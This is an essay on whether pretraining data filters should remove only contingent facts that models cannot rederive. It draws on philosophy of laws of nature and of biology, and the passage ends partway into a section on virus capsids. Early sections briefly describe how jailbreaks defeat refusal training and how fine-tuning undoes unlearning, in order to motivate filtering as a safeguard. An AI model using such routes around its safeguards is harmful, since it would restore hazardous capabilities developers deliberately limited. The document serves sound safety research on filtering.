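# Scientific Laws, Contingent Facts and What to Remove from AI Training Data

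## What would it mean to filter training data by derivability?

Pretraining data filtering removes chosen text from the data an AI model first trains on, so that the model does not learn what the text contains. Developers use it mainly to keep models from acquiring knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, for instance with biological or chemical weapons. One proposed rule for choosing what to remove, the derivability criterion, is to delete facts that a capable reasoner could not work out from the remaining text. These are facts that depend on history or on somebody's choice, such as an exact sequence or setting. Deleting general science achieves little, because the reasoner could presumably reconstruct it.

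### Pretraining and the filter

A large language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, software runs through an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make that token a little more probable. Nobody enters facts by hand. A model picks up chemistry or the rules of cricket because they help it predict text about those subjects. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model". Developers then refine the base model in post-training,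 teaching it among other things to follow instructions and to refuse some requests.

A pretraining filter removes documents before a model is trained on them. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic did this. A classifier, which is a small trained model, scored every document for harmfulness. The researchers discarded the documents that scored above a threshold and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. Lowering the threshold removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text.

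Filters can remove pieces of text smaller than a document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens, partly because unwanted material often appears in pages that are otherwise fine. Even small fragments can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in those pages.

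To evaluate a filter, researchers define a forget domain, where the filter should make the model worse, and a retain domain, where it should not. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the forget domain and all other subjects, including biology, as the retain domain. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. It was also a demanding test because so much of medicine is biology. Chen and colleagues similarly wanted to lower scores on questions related to weapons while preserving scores on ordinary chemistry and biology questions.

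Some AI developers already filter training data. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists filtering among five current kinds of safeguard. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, classes it as "capability limitation". Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reported that OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model released that year said the company had reused the filters it built for an earlier model, GPT-4o, with particular attention to hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed several developers' public statements and found none that gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, or how it had checked the effect. Outsiders therefore find it hard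 to tell which rule, if any, a given company follows.

### Why a developer might want an ignorant model

Most other safeguards leave the knowledge in place and try to control its use. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals. Separate classifiers can screen a model's inputs and outputs, but only while the developer runs the system. "Unlearning" methods try to erase a subject from a finished model, but they have held up poorly against fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of chosen examples. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid the existing unlearning techniques.

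Keeping a model ignorant of a subject looks like a more robust safeguard than training it to refuse. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language companion to the paper by O'Brien and colleagues, starts from the intuition that a model that knows nothing about a subject is of little help with it, even if the model has no working refusals.

Filtering training data is most appealing for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written. Copies run on private machines that OpenAI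 can't monitor, and their owners can switch off any external filter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers have to build in safeguards before release, and that those applied before the weights are trained last longest, because no later user can reactivate a capability that the model never learned.

This matters more as open models improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that advanced open models trail the best proprietary models by only several months. Some developers have already cited filtering as a reason why releasing their weights was acceptable, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body.

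A model can still learn a fact that was filtered out of its training data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) treats filtering as more resistant to fine-tuning than unlearning is, but looks for ways to make it more resistant still, which implies that its resistance is limited. Someone who has the missing documents can train a filtered model on them, paste the missing information into a prompt, or let the model search for it. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models make good use of information they receive through prompts or search. In all these cases, the fact comes from outside the model. The derivability criterion concerns whether the model can work out the fact from what the filter left behind, without anyone supplying it.

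### The argument for the criterion

When Chen and colleagues set their filter too aggressively, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. A developer therefore wants to delete only what is necessary, and the derivability criterion is meant to identify that material.

A combination padlock illustrates derivability. Inside are three wheels, each with a notch in its rim. Turning the dial moves the wheels, and when the three notches line up, a bar drops into them and the shackle comes free. Someone who understood wheels and levers but had never seen inside a lock could work out a design like this by thinking about it. No amount of thinking about mechanics would tell them that the code is 12, 31, 7, because whoever set it could have chosen other numbers and the lock would have worked as well. If a library lost both its book on locks and the slip of paper with the code, a good engineer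 could rewrite the book but would have no way to derive the code.

Applied to training data, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Capable models can rederive general science from the knowledge that remains after a filter has removed it.
2. Removing general science costs a model much of its useful ability.
3. Capable models cannot rederive contingent facts, meaning truths that depend on particular conditions or past events and do not follow from laws of nature alone.
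4. Therefore a pretraining filter should target contingent facts that are hazardous, and should leave general science in the data.

Each premise seems plausible at first. In support of premise 1, people have already worked out general science once, starting from much less than a filtered corpus would still contain. The trouble Chen and colleagues had with neighbouring subjects is the kind that premise 2 describes. The lock example supports premise 3, and a similar idea appears in the research literature. O'Brien and colleagues wondered why filtering seemed to work for hazardous biology when other groups had found it disappointing for toxic language. They conjectured that filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of the training documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge. Their conjecture is about how models acquire facts and leaves open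 whether a model could reason its way back to them, but it singles out much the same facts as premise 3.

### Five distinctions in one

The argument conflates at least five distinctions by treating "general", "rederivable" and "contingent" as though they all divided facts into the same two groups. The lock example can show how these distinctions differ.

The contrast between *general and specific* is a matter of how precisely a text states particulars, and it comes in degrees. "Locks have moving parts" is general, "this lock has three notched wheels" is more specific, and the combination "12, 31, 7" is as specific as a text can get. This is the easiest of the five contrasts for a filter to detect because it is visible in the text itself.

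Whether a truth is *necessary or contingent* depends on whether it could have been otherwise, not on how it is worded. In the strictest sense, only the truths of logic and mathematics are necessary. The criterion needs a looser sense that also includes whatever the laws of nature require, so it depends on what makes something a law, which philosophers dispute. This distinction is independent of the previous one. It is a specific fact that a wheel with a radius of two centimetres has a rim of about 12.6 centimetres, but it is necessary because it follows from geometry. "All the padlocks in this shop have forty numbers on the dial" is a general statement, yet it is true only because of what the shopkeeper happened to order.

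Whether a fact is derivable depends on who is reasoning and what they already know. Suppose the manufacturer computes every code from the serial number on the back of the lock, using a fixed rule. The code is still contingent, since the manufacturer could have chosen another rule, but anyone who has the rule and the serial number can derive it. A hash, by contrast, is a string of characters that a fixed public procedure computes from some input. It looks like noise, but given the input and the procedure, it could not have been different. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, observed in 2024 that language models can recite the hashes of common numbers, and he offered this as an example of memorisation, even though anyone can derive those hashes by running the procedure. The meaning of "derivable" also depends on how much time, computation and equipment the reasoner may use, so a definition has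 to specify these limits.

A string is *compressible* if a description shorter than the string is enough to reproduce it. A combination lock that uses three numbers from a dial of forty has 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 possible codes. If the owner chose the code at random, singling it out takes about 16 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 64,000), and no description can reliably do it in fewer. The lock's mechanism is different, because one description covers every lock of that design. "Incompressible" and "not derivable" often coincide, but they aren't equivalent. If an owner sets the code to 10, 20, 30, it has a short description, "count up in tens", but an engineer still cannot derive it from mechanics.

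The last distinction is between *harmless and hazardous* knowledge, which depends on what somebody could do with it. A three-digit code is harmless if it opens an empty locker but hazardous if it opens a cabinet of controlled drugs. General knowledge can also be hazardous. Understanding locks, for example, is dual-use because it helps burglars as well as locksmiths. Chen and colleagues note that generic scientific ability may likewise help malicious users along with legitimate ones, so they leave open how precisely a filter can be targeted. Whether a fact is specific, contingent, underivable or incompressible doesn't determine whether it is dangerous, so the conclusion of the argument has to add "that are hazardous" as a separate condition.

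Given these distinctions, the premises don't cover every kind of fact. Premise 1 is about *general* science and premise 3 is about *contingent* facts, but the opposite of general is specific and the opposite of contingent is necessary. The size of the wheel's rim and the dials in the shop fall under neither premise, so the argument doesn't settle what to do with facts like them. There is also a practical difficulty, because a filter has only the text to work with. It can detect that a passage is full of exact values, but the passage doesn't show whether those values follow from something else in the corpus. Anyone who built a filter on this criterion would probably end up using specificity as a stand-in for underivability.

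### Which parts are philosophy and which are experiment

Premise 2 is the most plainly empirical. One could test it by training one model with general science and another without it, then measuring how much worse the second performs on the retain domain. How large a loss counts as "much" is a value judgment.

Premise 1 is also empirical, once we specify what counts as general science, which model does the deriving and what resources it has. Researchers can test it by withholding material from training and checking whether the model can still derive it. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports experiments of roughly this kind, in which the text that carries a skill stays in the corpus but the models are not trained to predict the relevant tokens. Casper and colleagues list a closely related open problem, namely whether unsafe capabilities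 can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved.

Premises 1 and 2 also constrain each other. If a model could rederive general science quickly and easily, removing that science from its training data would hardly reduce its usefulness. For both premises to hold, rederivation must be slow or patchy enough to disrupt everyday work, but still feasible for someone determined to misuse the model.

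Premise 3 is partly true by definition, since contingent facts do not follow from laws alone. It also depends on whether there is a principled line between laws and everything else, which is a philosophical question. Premise 1 depends on the answer too, if "general science" means the laws and what follows from them. But a fact that does not follow from laws alone might still be rederived with the help of other contingent facts, as the code can be from the serial number. A filtered corpus still contains an enormous number of contingent facts, and only experiments can show how often they allow a missing one to be rederived.

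The step to the conclusion is a practical judgement that the harm prevented is worth the ability lost, rather than a claim from philosophy of science or an experimental result. It also assumes that deleting certain documents will delete the corresponding ability. Tse and colleagues are cautious about that assumption, noting that research has not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

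## What separates a law of nature from a fact that happens to hold?

The derivability criterion depends on the distinction between what the laws of nature require and what merely happens to be so. Philosophers usually introduce this distinction with two true sentences, "No gold sphere is a mile wide" and "No uranium sphere is a mile wide," which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* presents together.

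Both sentences are presumably true everywhere and at all times. But nothing in physics would stop a civilisation with enough gold from casting a mile-wide ball of it. A ball of the right kind of uranium would blow apart long before it reached that size, because a chain reaction starts once the uranium exceeds its critical mass. The uranium sentence therefore supports a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in circumstances that never arose. Here the claim is that if someone had tried to build the sphere, they would have failed. The gold sentence supports no such claim, so it looks like an accidental generalization, a general statement that merely happens to be true.

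The two sentences differ by a single word, so their grammar cannot explain why only one looks like a law. Their scope cannot explain it either, since both cover the whole universe. Galileo's law of free fall gives the acceleration of falling bodies on only one planet, and people still call it a law.

### Five accounts of lawhood

On the simplest account, laws are just regularities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* lists the conditions a regularity must meet to be a law: it is a truth about the world and not of logic, it holds at every time and place, it contains no proper names, it is universal or statistical, and it has an if-then form. The gold sentence meets all of them. So does "No moa lives beyond twelve", in an example that goes back to Karl Popper. Suppose this is true of moas, the extinct flightless birds of New Zealand, because the longest-lived one died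 of an infection at twelve. But suppose it had a healthy brother, an hour younger, which a hunter shot ten minutes before the older bird died. Without the hunter, the brother would have broken the record, so the age limit can hardly be a law.

Defenders of the regularity account can accept the result, since for them "physically impossible" only means that something never happens anywhere. Their position is consistent, but it doesn't help someone designing a filter. The age of the oldest moa would count as a law, even though nobody could work it out from general biology.

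David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), kept the idea that laws are regularities but proposed a way to decide which regularities count as laws. Truths about the universe can be organised into many different deductive systems, each consisting of a set of axioms and everything that follows from them. A system is strong if it contains a lot of information, and simple if its axioms are. A system that listed every truth as an axiom would be very strong but not at all simple, while one that contained only "2 + 2 = 4" would be very simple but weak. For Lewis, the laws are the regularities that belong to the system with the best balance of strength and simplicity, with the fundamental laws as its axioms and the derived laws as its theorems.

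The uranium sentence plausibly belongs to the best system because it follows from quantum theory and truths about what uranium is like. The gold sentence would need its own axiom, which would add very little information. The best system is like a compressed file, a short text from which one could recover a great deal of information.

Tooley (1977) argued against such accounts in *The Nature of Laws* by describing a world with ten types of fundamental particle. Two particles can meet in 55 kinds of encounter, counting pairs of the same type. Scientists have studied 54 of these and found a law for each, none related to any other. The remaining kind is between particles of types X and Y, which are positioned so that they never meet. It seems reasonable to think that there is a law about what would happen if they did. But the complete history of that world fits many rival laws about X and Y equally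 well, so a system based only on what happens cannot determine which one holds. Lewis's allies reply that there is no further fact about which one holds.

Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Tim Maudlin and John Roberts, bears more directly on training data. The planets of the solar system orbit in roughly the same plane because of how the system formed. Adding that regularity to Lewis's system would require one short axiom and yield a lot of information, so a piece of history might qualify as a law. Lewis allowed particular facts, perhaps about the Big Bang, into the best system without counting them as laws, but that does not obviously help here, because the planets' shared plane is a regularity.

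Dretske (1977), in *Laws of Nature*, argued that no method of selecting regularities could identify the laws. Diamonds have a refractive index of 2.419, a measure of how strongly they bend light, and Dretske treats this as a law. Suppose that, by coincidence, all diamonds, and nothing else, were mined in a dark rock called kimberlite. Everything mined in kimberlite would then have a refractive index of 2.419, but that need not be a law. If we replace one description in a general statement with another that fits the same objects, the statement stays true but may no longer be a law. Dretske concluded that laws are about properties, such as being a diamond and having a certain refractive index, rather than the objects that have them.

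Tooley and David Armstrong reached similar views. In Armstrong's version, a law is a relation of necessitation between two universals, which are properties that many things can share. If F-ness necessitates G-ness, every F is a G. This view also allows for a law about X and Y particles that never meet, because the relation can still hold between the two properties. It is hard to explain what the relation is and why it should constrain any actual object. Lewis objected that calling it "necessitation" does not give it that power, any more than being named Armstrong gives a man large biceps. Armstrong later answered that the relation is causation, which he said holds between types of event as well as between particular events. Critics then asked how the same relation could hold between both.

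Dispositional essentialists, among them Brian Ellis and Alexander Bird, hold that laws are necessary because they follow from the nature of properties. In their view, repelling like charges is part of what charge is. A property that didn't do this would not be charge, so the law that like charges repel could not have been false. Yet it seems possible for an object to travel faster than light, just as it seems possible for it to be raining in Paris. Essentialists reply that being able to imagine something does not show that it is possible. Critics point out that essentialists themselves appear to rely on imagination when they classify other truths as contingent.

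Essentialists also have to explain why physicists need experiments if laws are necessary. They borrow an answer from Saul Kripke, who argued that people can discover some necessary truths only by observation. If he is right, someone who lacks the observations cannot work out even a law that could not have been otherwise.

The remaining account begins with counterfactuals. Lange (1999), in *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*, gives cases in which an accident would remain true under a "what if" supposition that would make a law false. These cases count against the view that laws hold under more such suppositions than accidents do. Suppose all the wires on a table happen to be copper. If copper had been an insulator, the wires would still have been copper, even though the law that copper conducts electricity would have been false.

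Lange's solution is to test whole sets of truths. Each set includes everything that follows from its members, leaving aside claims about which truths are laws. A set is stable if all its members would still have been true under any supposition consistent with the set. The truths of logic trivially form a stable set, and so does the set of all truths, because no false supposition is consistent with it. Lange argues that among the sets between these extremes, the one made up of the laws and their consequences is stable, and none that contains an accident is.

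A book of dry, well-made matches shows how the test works. Nobody ever strikes one, so they all stay unlit. If we add that truth to the laws, the enlarged set is consistent with somebody striking a match, because the laws do not imply that the match is dry or that there is oxygen in the room. But if somebody had struck one, it would have lit. The added truth would then have been false, so the enlarged set is unstable.

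The main worry is circularity. Tooley pointed out that people use laws to judge what would have happened, so counterfactuals cannot also explain what laws are. Lange's 1999 paper allows that the counterfactuals may hold because of the laws, but in later work he argued that facts about what would have happened make something a law.

### Degrees instead of a boundary

Lange concludes that laws and accidents differ in kind. Sandra Mitchell (2000), in *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, holds that they differ by degrees. Every scientific generalization, Mitchell argues, depends on conditions that could have been otherwise, so contingency alone cannot separate laws from accidents. What varies is how lasting and widespread those conditions are, which Mitchell calls stability, and how firmly they fix the outcome, from a mere probability up to certainty, which Mitchell calls strength. (Neither word has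 the meaning that Lange or Lewis gives it.)

Mitchell ranks some familiar examples from least to most contingent. The conservation of mass-energy is at the top, closest to the ideal of a law. Lower down is the claim that no sphere of uranium-235 is more than 100 metres across, followed by Galileo's law of free fall, which depends on the mass of the Earth. The gold sphere comes immediately after Galileo's law, then one of Mendel's laws of inheritance. At the bottom is the claim that all the coins in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's pocket are copper.

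The gold claim, the standard example of an accident, thus ranks only two places below the uranium claim, the standard example of a law. Mitchell thinks these two have more in common than the gold claim has with the claim about the coins. Anyone could make the coin claim false by dropping a quarter into the pocket, but making the gold claim false would require changing how much gold the stars produced and where it collected.

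The argument for ranking generalizations in this way is practical. In *Pragmatic Laws* (1997), Mitchell observes that scientists use generalizations to form expectations about new cases, and so need to know under what conditions each one holds. The conservation of mass fails in nuclear reactions, but scientists rely on it every day. If only universal and exceptionless truths count as laws, then most generalizations in working science belong in the same category as the one about the coins.

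Mitchell's scale has no rule for weighing a condition that is widespread but temporary against one that is local but permanent, so placing many generalizations on it is a matter of judgment. Lange's copper wire example also shows that we cannot rank truths by checking which one holds under the wider range of suppositions.

Both positions cause trouble for the derivability criterion. If Lange is right that the boundary is sharp, it probably puts much of an ordinary chemistry textbook on the contingent side, and philosophers dispute whether biology has any laws at all. If Mitchell is right, a developer has to choose a cut-off, and the theory of laws doesn't supply one.

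### Which generalizations can people learn from examples?

The criterion keeps some of its appeal despite these disputes because it reflects a difference in how people learn, which Goodman described in *The New Riddle of Induction* (1954). Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives some reason to expect that the next piece will, but finding that one man in a lecture room is a third son gives no reason to expect that the man beside him is one. Each observation is an instance of a generalization, but Goodman held that instances support a generalization only if it is "lawlike", meaning that it would be a law if it were true.

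Evidence supports a conjecture, in the sense meant here, only if it makes the unexamined cases more likely to resemble the examined ones. Dretske imagines someone who conjectures that a fair coin will land heads ten times in a row. The chance of this is 1 in 1,024 at the start and 1 in 2 after nine heads. The conjecture has become far more probable, but only because nine of the ten tosses that could have refuted it have already landed heads. The chance of heads on the tenth toss is still one half.

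Arbitrary facts are like coin tosses. Knowing the randomly chosen codes of nine padlocks does not help someone guess the tenth, but someone who has tested nine pieces of copper can be fairly confident about how the next will behave. This is the best reason to think a model could recover a missing regularity, but not a missing code, from the examples left in its training data.

Goodman's rule has exceptions, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. If the first fifty of a hundred men in a room all turn out to be third sons, it is reasonable to think the next man is more likely to be one too, because the organisers may have invited only third sons. No law of nature connects the men, but given some background knowledge, facts about some of them are evidence about the others. Similarly, if nine padlock owners turn out to have used their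 birthdays as codes, the tenth owner's code becomes much easier to guess.

Goodman also showed why it is hard to tell from a statement's wording whether it is lawlike. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before some chosen future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalizations make different predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. The date in the definition of "grue" is not enough to rule it out, because someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green".

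### Lawhood and derivability come apart

Being a law and being derivable are different properties, as an example from astronomy shows.

Consider a planet of mass *m* that moves around the sun in a circle of radius *r* and takes a time *T* to complete an orbit. To stay on the circle it needs an inward pull of 4π²*mr*/*T*². By Newton's law, gravity provides a pull of *GMm*/*r*², where *M* is the mass of the sun and *G*, the gravitational constant, sets the strength of gravity everywhere. Equating the two gives

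*T*² = 4π²*r*³/*GM*.

It follows that a planet four times as far from the sun as another takes eight times as long to go round, since 4³ is 64 and the square root of 64 is 8. A student could derive this result, which is a version of Kepler's third law, from Newton's laws alone. The value of *G* is as much a part of the law of gravity as the rest of the formula, but it can't be derived from the formula, so physicists have to measure it.

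There will be a total solar eclipse on 2 August 2027. This fact is not a law, since the sun, moon and Earth might have had other positions and speeds. But an astronomer who knows their positions and speeds at one moment can calculate the date from the laws of motion. Someone who doesn't know those laws can still find the date by addition, because eclipses tend to recur after 18 years and about 11 days, and there was a total eclipse on 22 July 2009.

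The padlock code completes the set.

| | Derivable from other available knowledge | Requires a measurement or a record |
|---|---|---|
| Law, or part of one | A planet four times as far from the sun takes eight times as long to orbit it | The value of the gravitational constant |
| Not a law | The date of the 2027 solar eclipse | A padlock code that the owner chose at random |

The argument for the criterion works for the orbit ratio and the padlock code, but not for the gravitational constant or the eclipse date. Its first premise was that capable models can rederive general science, but the gravitational constant is as general as anything in science and still had to be measured. Tooley's imaginary world contains a purer case, since a physicist there who knew the other 54 laws perfectly could not infer the one about X and Y. The third premise was that models cannot rederive contingent facts,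 but astronomers routinely derive the eclipse date, which is contingent.

A truth can follow from laws without being a law itself. In Lange's example, many nineteenth-century chemists thought it was a law that nitrogen has an atomic weight of 14, and also a law that the weights of the chain-like hydrocarbons, such as methane and propane, differ by multiples of 14. Together these imply that the hydrocarbon weights differ by multiples of the weight of nitrogen, but the chemists regarded that as a coincidence.

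The table's columns are less firm than its rows, because whether a fact can be derived depends on the reasoner's knowledge and resources. Sulfur anywhere boils at 444.6 °C at ordinary pressure, and this presumably follows from quantum theory, but a chemist who needed the figure would look it up or measure it. A filter meant to remove "exact parameters" would treat the boiling point as a contingent detail, although it is at least as lawful as Galileo's figure for falling bodies.

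The same reasoning, taken far enough, also applies to the padlock code. In Lewis's definition, a world is deterministic if no two possible worlds that obey its laws could share an early history and then diverge. In such a world, the laws and the state of the universe a thousand years ago would determine which code the owner chooses. Nobody could gather the data or do the calculation, but the code would still be derivable in principle, as the eclipse is. Only a limit on how much data and computation the derivation may use would distinguish the two.

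### Could a reviewer sort documents this way?

A reviewer who had to mark scientific pages "law" or "contingent" could easily apply the regularity account, because most of its conditions concern the form of a sentence, but it would count the accidental generalization about moas as a law. To use Lewis's account, the reviewer would have to know what the best system of all truths contains. Lewis says that nobody has solved the problem of defining simplicity, and that some derived laws may have no finite derivation. Relations between universals are no easier to check, since Tooley accepts that they appear to be unobservable. To identify laws from the essences of things, the reviewer would first need to know those essences, which scientists discover by discovering the laws.

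Lange's test is more practical. A reviewer with a general education can ask whether a statement would still have been true if somebody had acted differently, and will get the moas, the coins and the conservation of energy right. Mitchell's scale may suit the job better still, because it allows a score rather than a verdict, and a filter can compare a score with a threshold. Neither method works from the text alone. Tooley describes a law that gives things of a certain kind a 0.999999999 probability of having some property. If there are very few such things, they may well all have it. The sentence "everything of this kind has the property" would then be true and look just like a law without being one, and a reviewer could discover this only by knowing the underlying theory.

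Even a reviewer who made no mistakes would be sorting by the wrong property. They would keep the measured constants as laws, though a model could not rederive them, and remove the eclipse dates, though anyone with an astronomy textbook and some old observations could recalculate them. Most pages would also not fit a single label. An almanac page might explain why eclipses happen, give a measured distance to the moon, and list the next ten eclipse dates. To judge what deleting that page would achieve, the reviewer would have to consider what someone would need to rederive each item, and whether the remaining data contains it.

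## Does the biology of pathogens have laws of its own?

Much of what developers want to keep out of a model is biology, but under the derivability criterion they would leave general biology in the training data. This assumes that general biology consists of laws, or at least of truths that someone could work out as easily as the ratio between two planets' years. Many philosophers of biology doubt this. If biology has no laws of its own, a reviewer who kept only laws and their consequences would have to delete most of an ordinary biology textbook, including the harmless chapters.

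### Evolution makes regularities and breaks them

*The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* (Beatty 1995) is the best-known statement of the doubt that biology has laws of its own. It divides all generalizations about the living world into two groups. Some belong to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or follow from these together with initial conditions (the state from which a process starts). The others are "distinctively biological, in which case they describe contingent outcomes of evolution". Since a law is supposed to be more than contingently true, the paper concludes that biology has no laws of its own and that the laws organisms obey come from other sciences.

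The Krebs cycle, a chain of eight reactions by which cells that use oxygen get energy from food, shows how fine the division between laws and contingent facts can be. Chemistry determines that these substances react in this way, with these enzymes and at this temperature, regardless of how life evolved. But the fact that organisms which use oxygen break down carbohydrates through these eight steps is a matter of history, because it depends on which organisms carry the genes for the enzymes. A single textbook diagram conveys both claims, so a filter could not delete one and keep the other.

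The same argument is made about Mendel's law of segregation, under which a sexual organism with two versions of a gene passes each version to half of its egg or sperm cells. But organisms inherit the machinery that makes those cells, and some genes bias the split. Biologists therefore have to explain why an even split is so common, and they look to natural selection for the reason.

Beatty calls such regularities contingent for two reasons. First, evolution can undo a regularity it has produced, because circumstances change and new mutations arise. Second, exceptions already exist. Some organisms that use oxygen bypass two of the eight steps in the Krebs cycle, and many pairs of genes do not divide evenly.

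The stronger argument is that evolution could have gone differently, even from the same starting point and under the same pressures. Useful mutations do not necessarily occur when they are needed, and most problems have more than one solution. Darwin thought that orchids had descended from a single form and that all of them needed insects to carry pollen between plants, yet the part of the flower that had changed to lure or trap the insect differed between species. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared evolution to a videotape that would end differently each time somebody replayed it.

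Physics can explain part of Bergmann's rule, which says that within a warm-blooded species, the races in cooler climates tend to be larger. If an animal doubles in length, height and width, its surface grows fourfold and its volume eightfold, so it has less skin per kilogram through which to lose heat. Someone who knows some geometry could work out that size helps in the cold, but not that a given species became larger, because thicker fur or burrowing would also have kept it warm. Beatty notes that biologists use such alternatives to explain exceptions to the rule.

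### Can a law include its own history?

Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, grants that evolution produced Mendel's rule and might not have, but denies that biology therefore has no laws. Let *I* stand for all the facts about an ancestral population that led to Mendel's rule, including which variants it contained and how well each survived and reproduced. Beatty argues that "if an organism is sexual, it divides its genes evenly" holds only because *I* obtained. Sober then forms a longer conditional: if *I* obtains at one time, the rule about sexual organisms will hold afterwards. Beatty's argument doesn't show that this longer statement is contingent. Sober adds that when scientists find that one event caused another, they expect some general connection to underlie it.

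Beatty had considered a similar move and replied that the same circumstances can lead to different outcomes. This is a good objection to a conditional that specifies one outcome, but a weaker objection to one that assigns each outcome a probability, which Sober also allows. Creath (2023), in *Biology as involving laws and inconceivable without them*, likewise holds that evolutionary theory contains statistical laws, and that accepting them is compatible with the basic commitments of those who call biology purely historical. But a law that gave the probability of fair segregation evolving would not establish whether it had evolved.

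Some of Sober's conditionals may be mathematical truths. The Hardy–Weinberg law of population genetics is a simple example. Suppose that 60 per cent of the copies of a gene in a very large population are version A and 40 per cent are version B, and that the organisms mate at random. Then 36 per cent of the offspring will have two copies of A (0.6 × 0.6), 16 per cent will have two copies of B, and the remaining 48 per cent will have one of each. If the offspring with one of each pass on A and B equally often, A will make up 60 per cent of the copies in the next generation (36 per cent plus half of 48 per cent). The proportions will stay the same in every generation as long as there is no selection, mutation or migration.

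Beatty counts this law as an evolutionary outcome because it depends on fair segregation. Brandon (1997), in *Does Biology Have Laws?*, calls it a piece of fairly simple mathematics. They are describing different claims. "If organisms mate at random and divide their genes evenly, the proportions stay the same" is arithmetic, and a student could rederive it in a few minutes. But the student would need evidence from real organisms to know that they divide their genes evenly.

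Sober is willing to call mathematical truths of this kind laws of evolution, and sees little point in arguing over what counts as "distinctively biological". The longer conditional may well be a law, but it poses a problem for a filter because only people who know that *I* obtained can use it, and the ancestral population disappeared long ago.

### How biology's contingency differs from that of physics

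Mitchell treats contingency as a matter of degree and thinks that Beatty and Sober both draw the contrast in the wrong place. Even Fourier's law, which describes how heat passes through a material, presupposes that the universe has not reached a uniform temperature. People don't mention that condition because it was probably settled in the first minutes after the Big Bang and is very unlikely to change. Beatty therefore cannot disqualify biological generalizations merely because they depend on conditions. But Sober uses a single letter, *I*, for all the conditions, which hides the fact that in biology they are numerous and unstable, and that slight differences among them can produce very different results.

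Reutlinger (2014), in *Natural Law and Universality in the Philosophy of Biology*, makes a related case with the second law of thermodynamics. When a hot iron bar touches a cold one, the two end up at the same temperature. Most philosophers and physicists think that the fundamental laws alone do not explain this. They add the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered one), which the fundamental laws did not require. Physicists still use the second law to explain and predict, so biologists may do the same with regularities that depend on special conditions. The absence of life on Mars also does not make Bergmann's rule false there, because the rule has nothing to apply to.

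A biological explanation is no worse than a physical one for depending on special conditions. But it is harder to rederive, because everyone can observe the conditions behind physics. A cup of tea going cold is evidence that the universe is not at a uniform temperature, while no everyday observation gives comparable evidence about the populations in which fair segregation evolved.

Brandon's account of how biologists spend their time supports this. Physicists expect a fundamental constant to have the same value everywhere, so one accurate measurement is enough. Evolutionary biologists have no such constants, so they have to measure the strength of selection or the rate of migration again for each population and environment. Brandon imagines a field of plants where conditions vary from place to place and year to year in a way that favours sexual over asexual reproduction. That regularity can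 explain why these plants reproduce sexually, and it supports the claim that a plant that made all its seeds asexually would have done worse. But it gives little reason to expect the same regularity in another field.

Of all these arguments, Brandon's most strongly supports the criterion's premise that models cannot rederive contingent facts. Someone who has lost the measurements from one field cannot replace them with measurements from the next. But Brandon's other main example counts against the premise that models can rederive general science. Nearly all life on Earth uses the same genetic code, which matches three-letter "words" in genetic material to the building blocks of proteins. Francis Crick called the code a frozen accident because it may have arisen by chance, but once many proteins depended on it, almost any change would have been disastrous. Brandon thinks it would be foolhardy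 to expect the same code in unrelated life on Mars. The code is about as general as anything in biology, yet a model probably could not rederive it from chemistry alone.

### The arithmetic of virus shells

A critic of Beatty could also produce a biological law. *Laws of biological design* (Morgan, 2010) proposes one about capsids, the protein shells in which viruses carry their genetic material.

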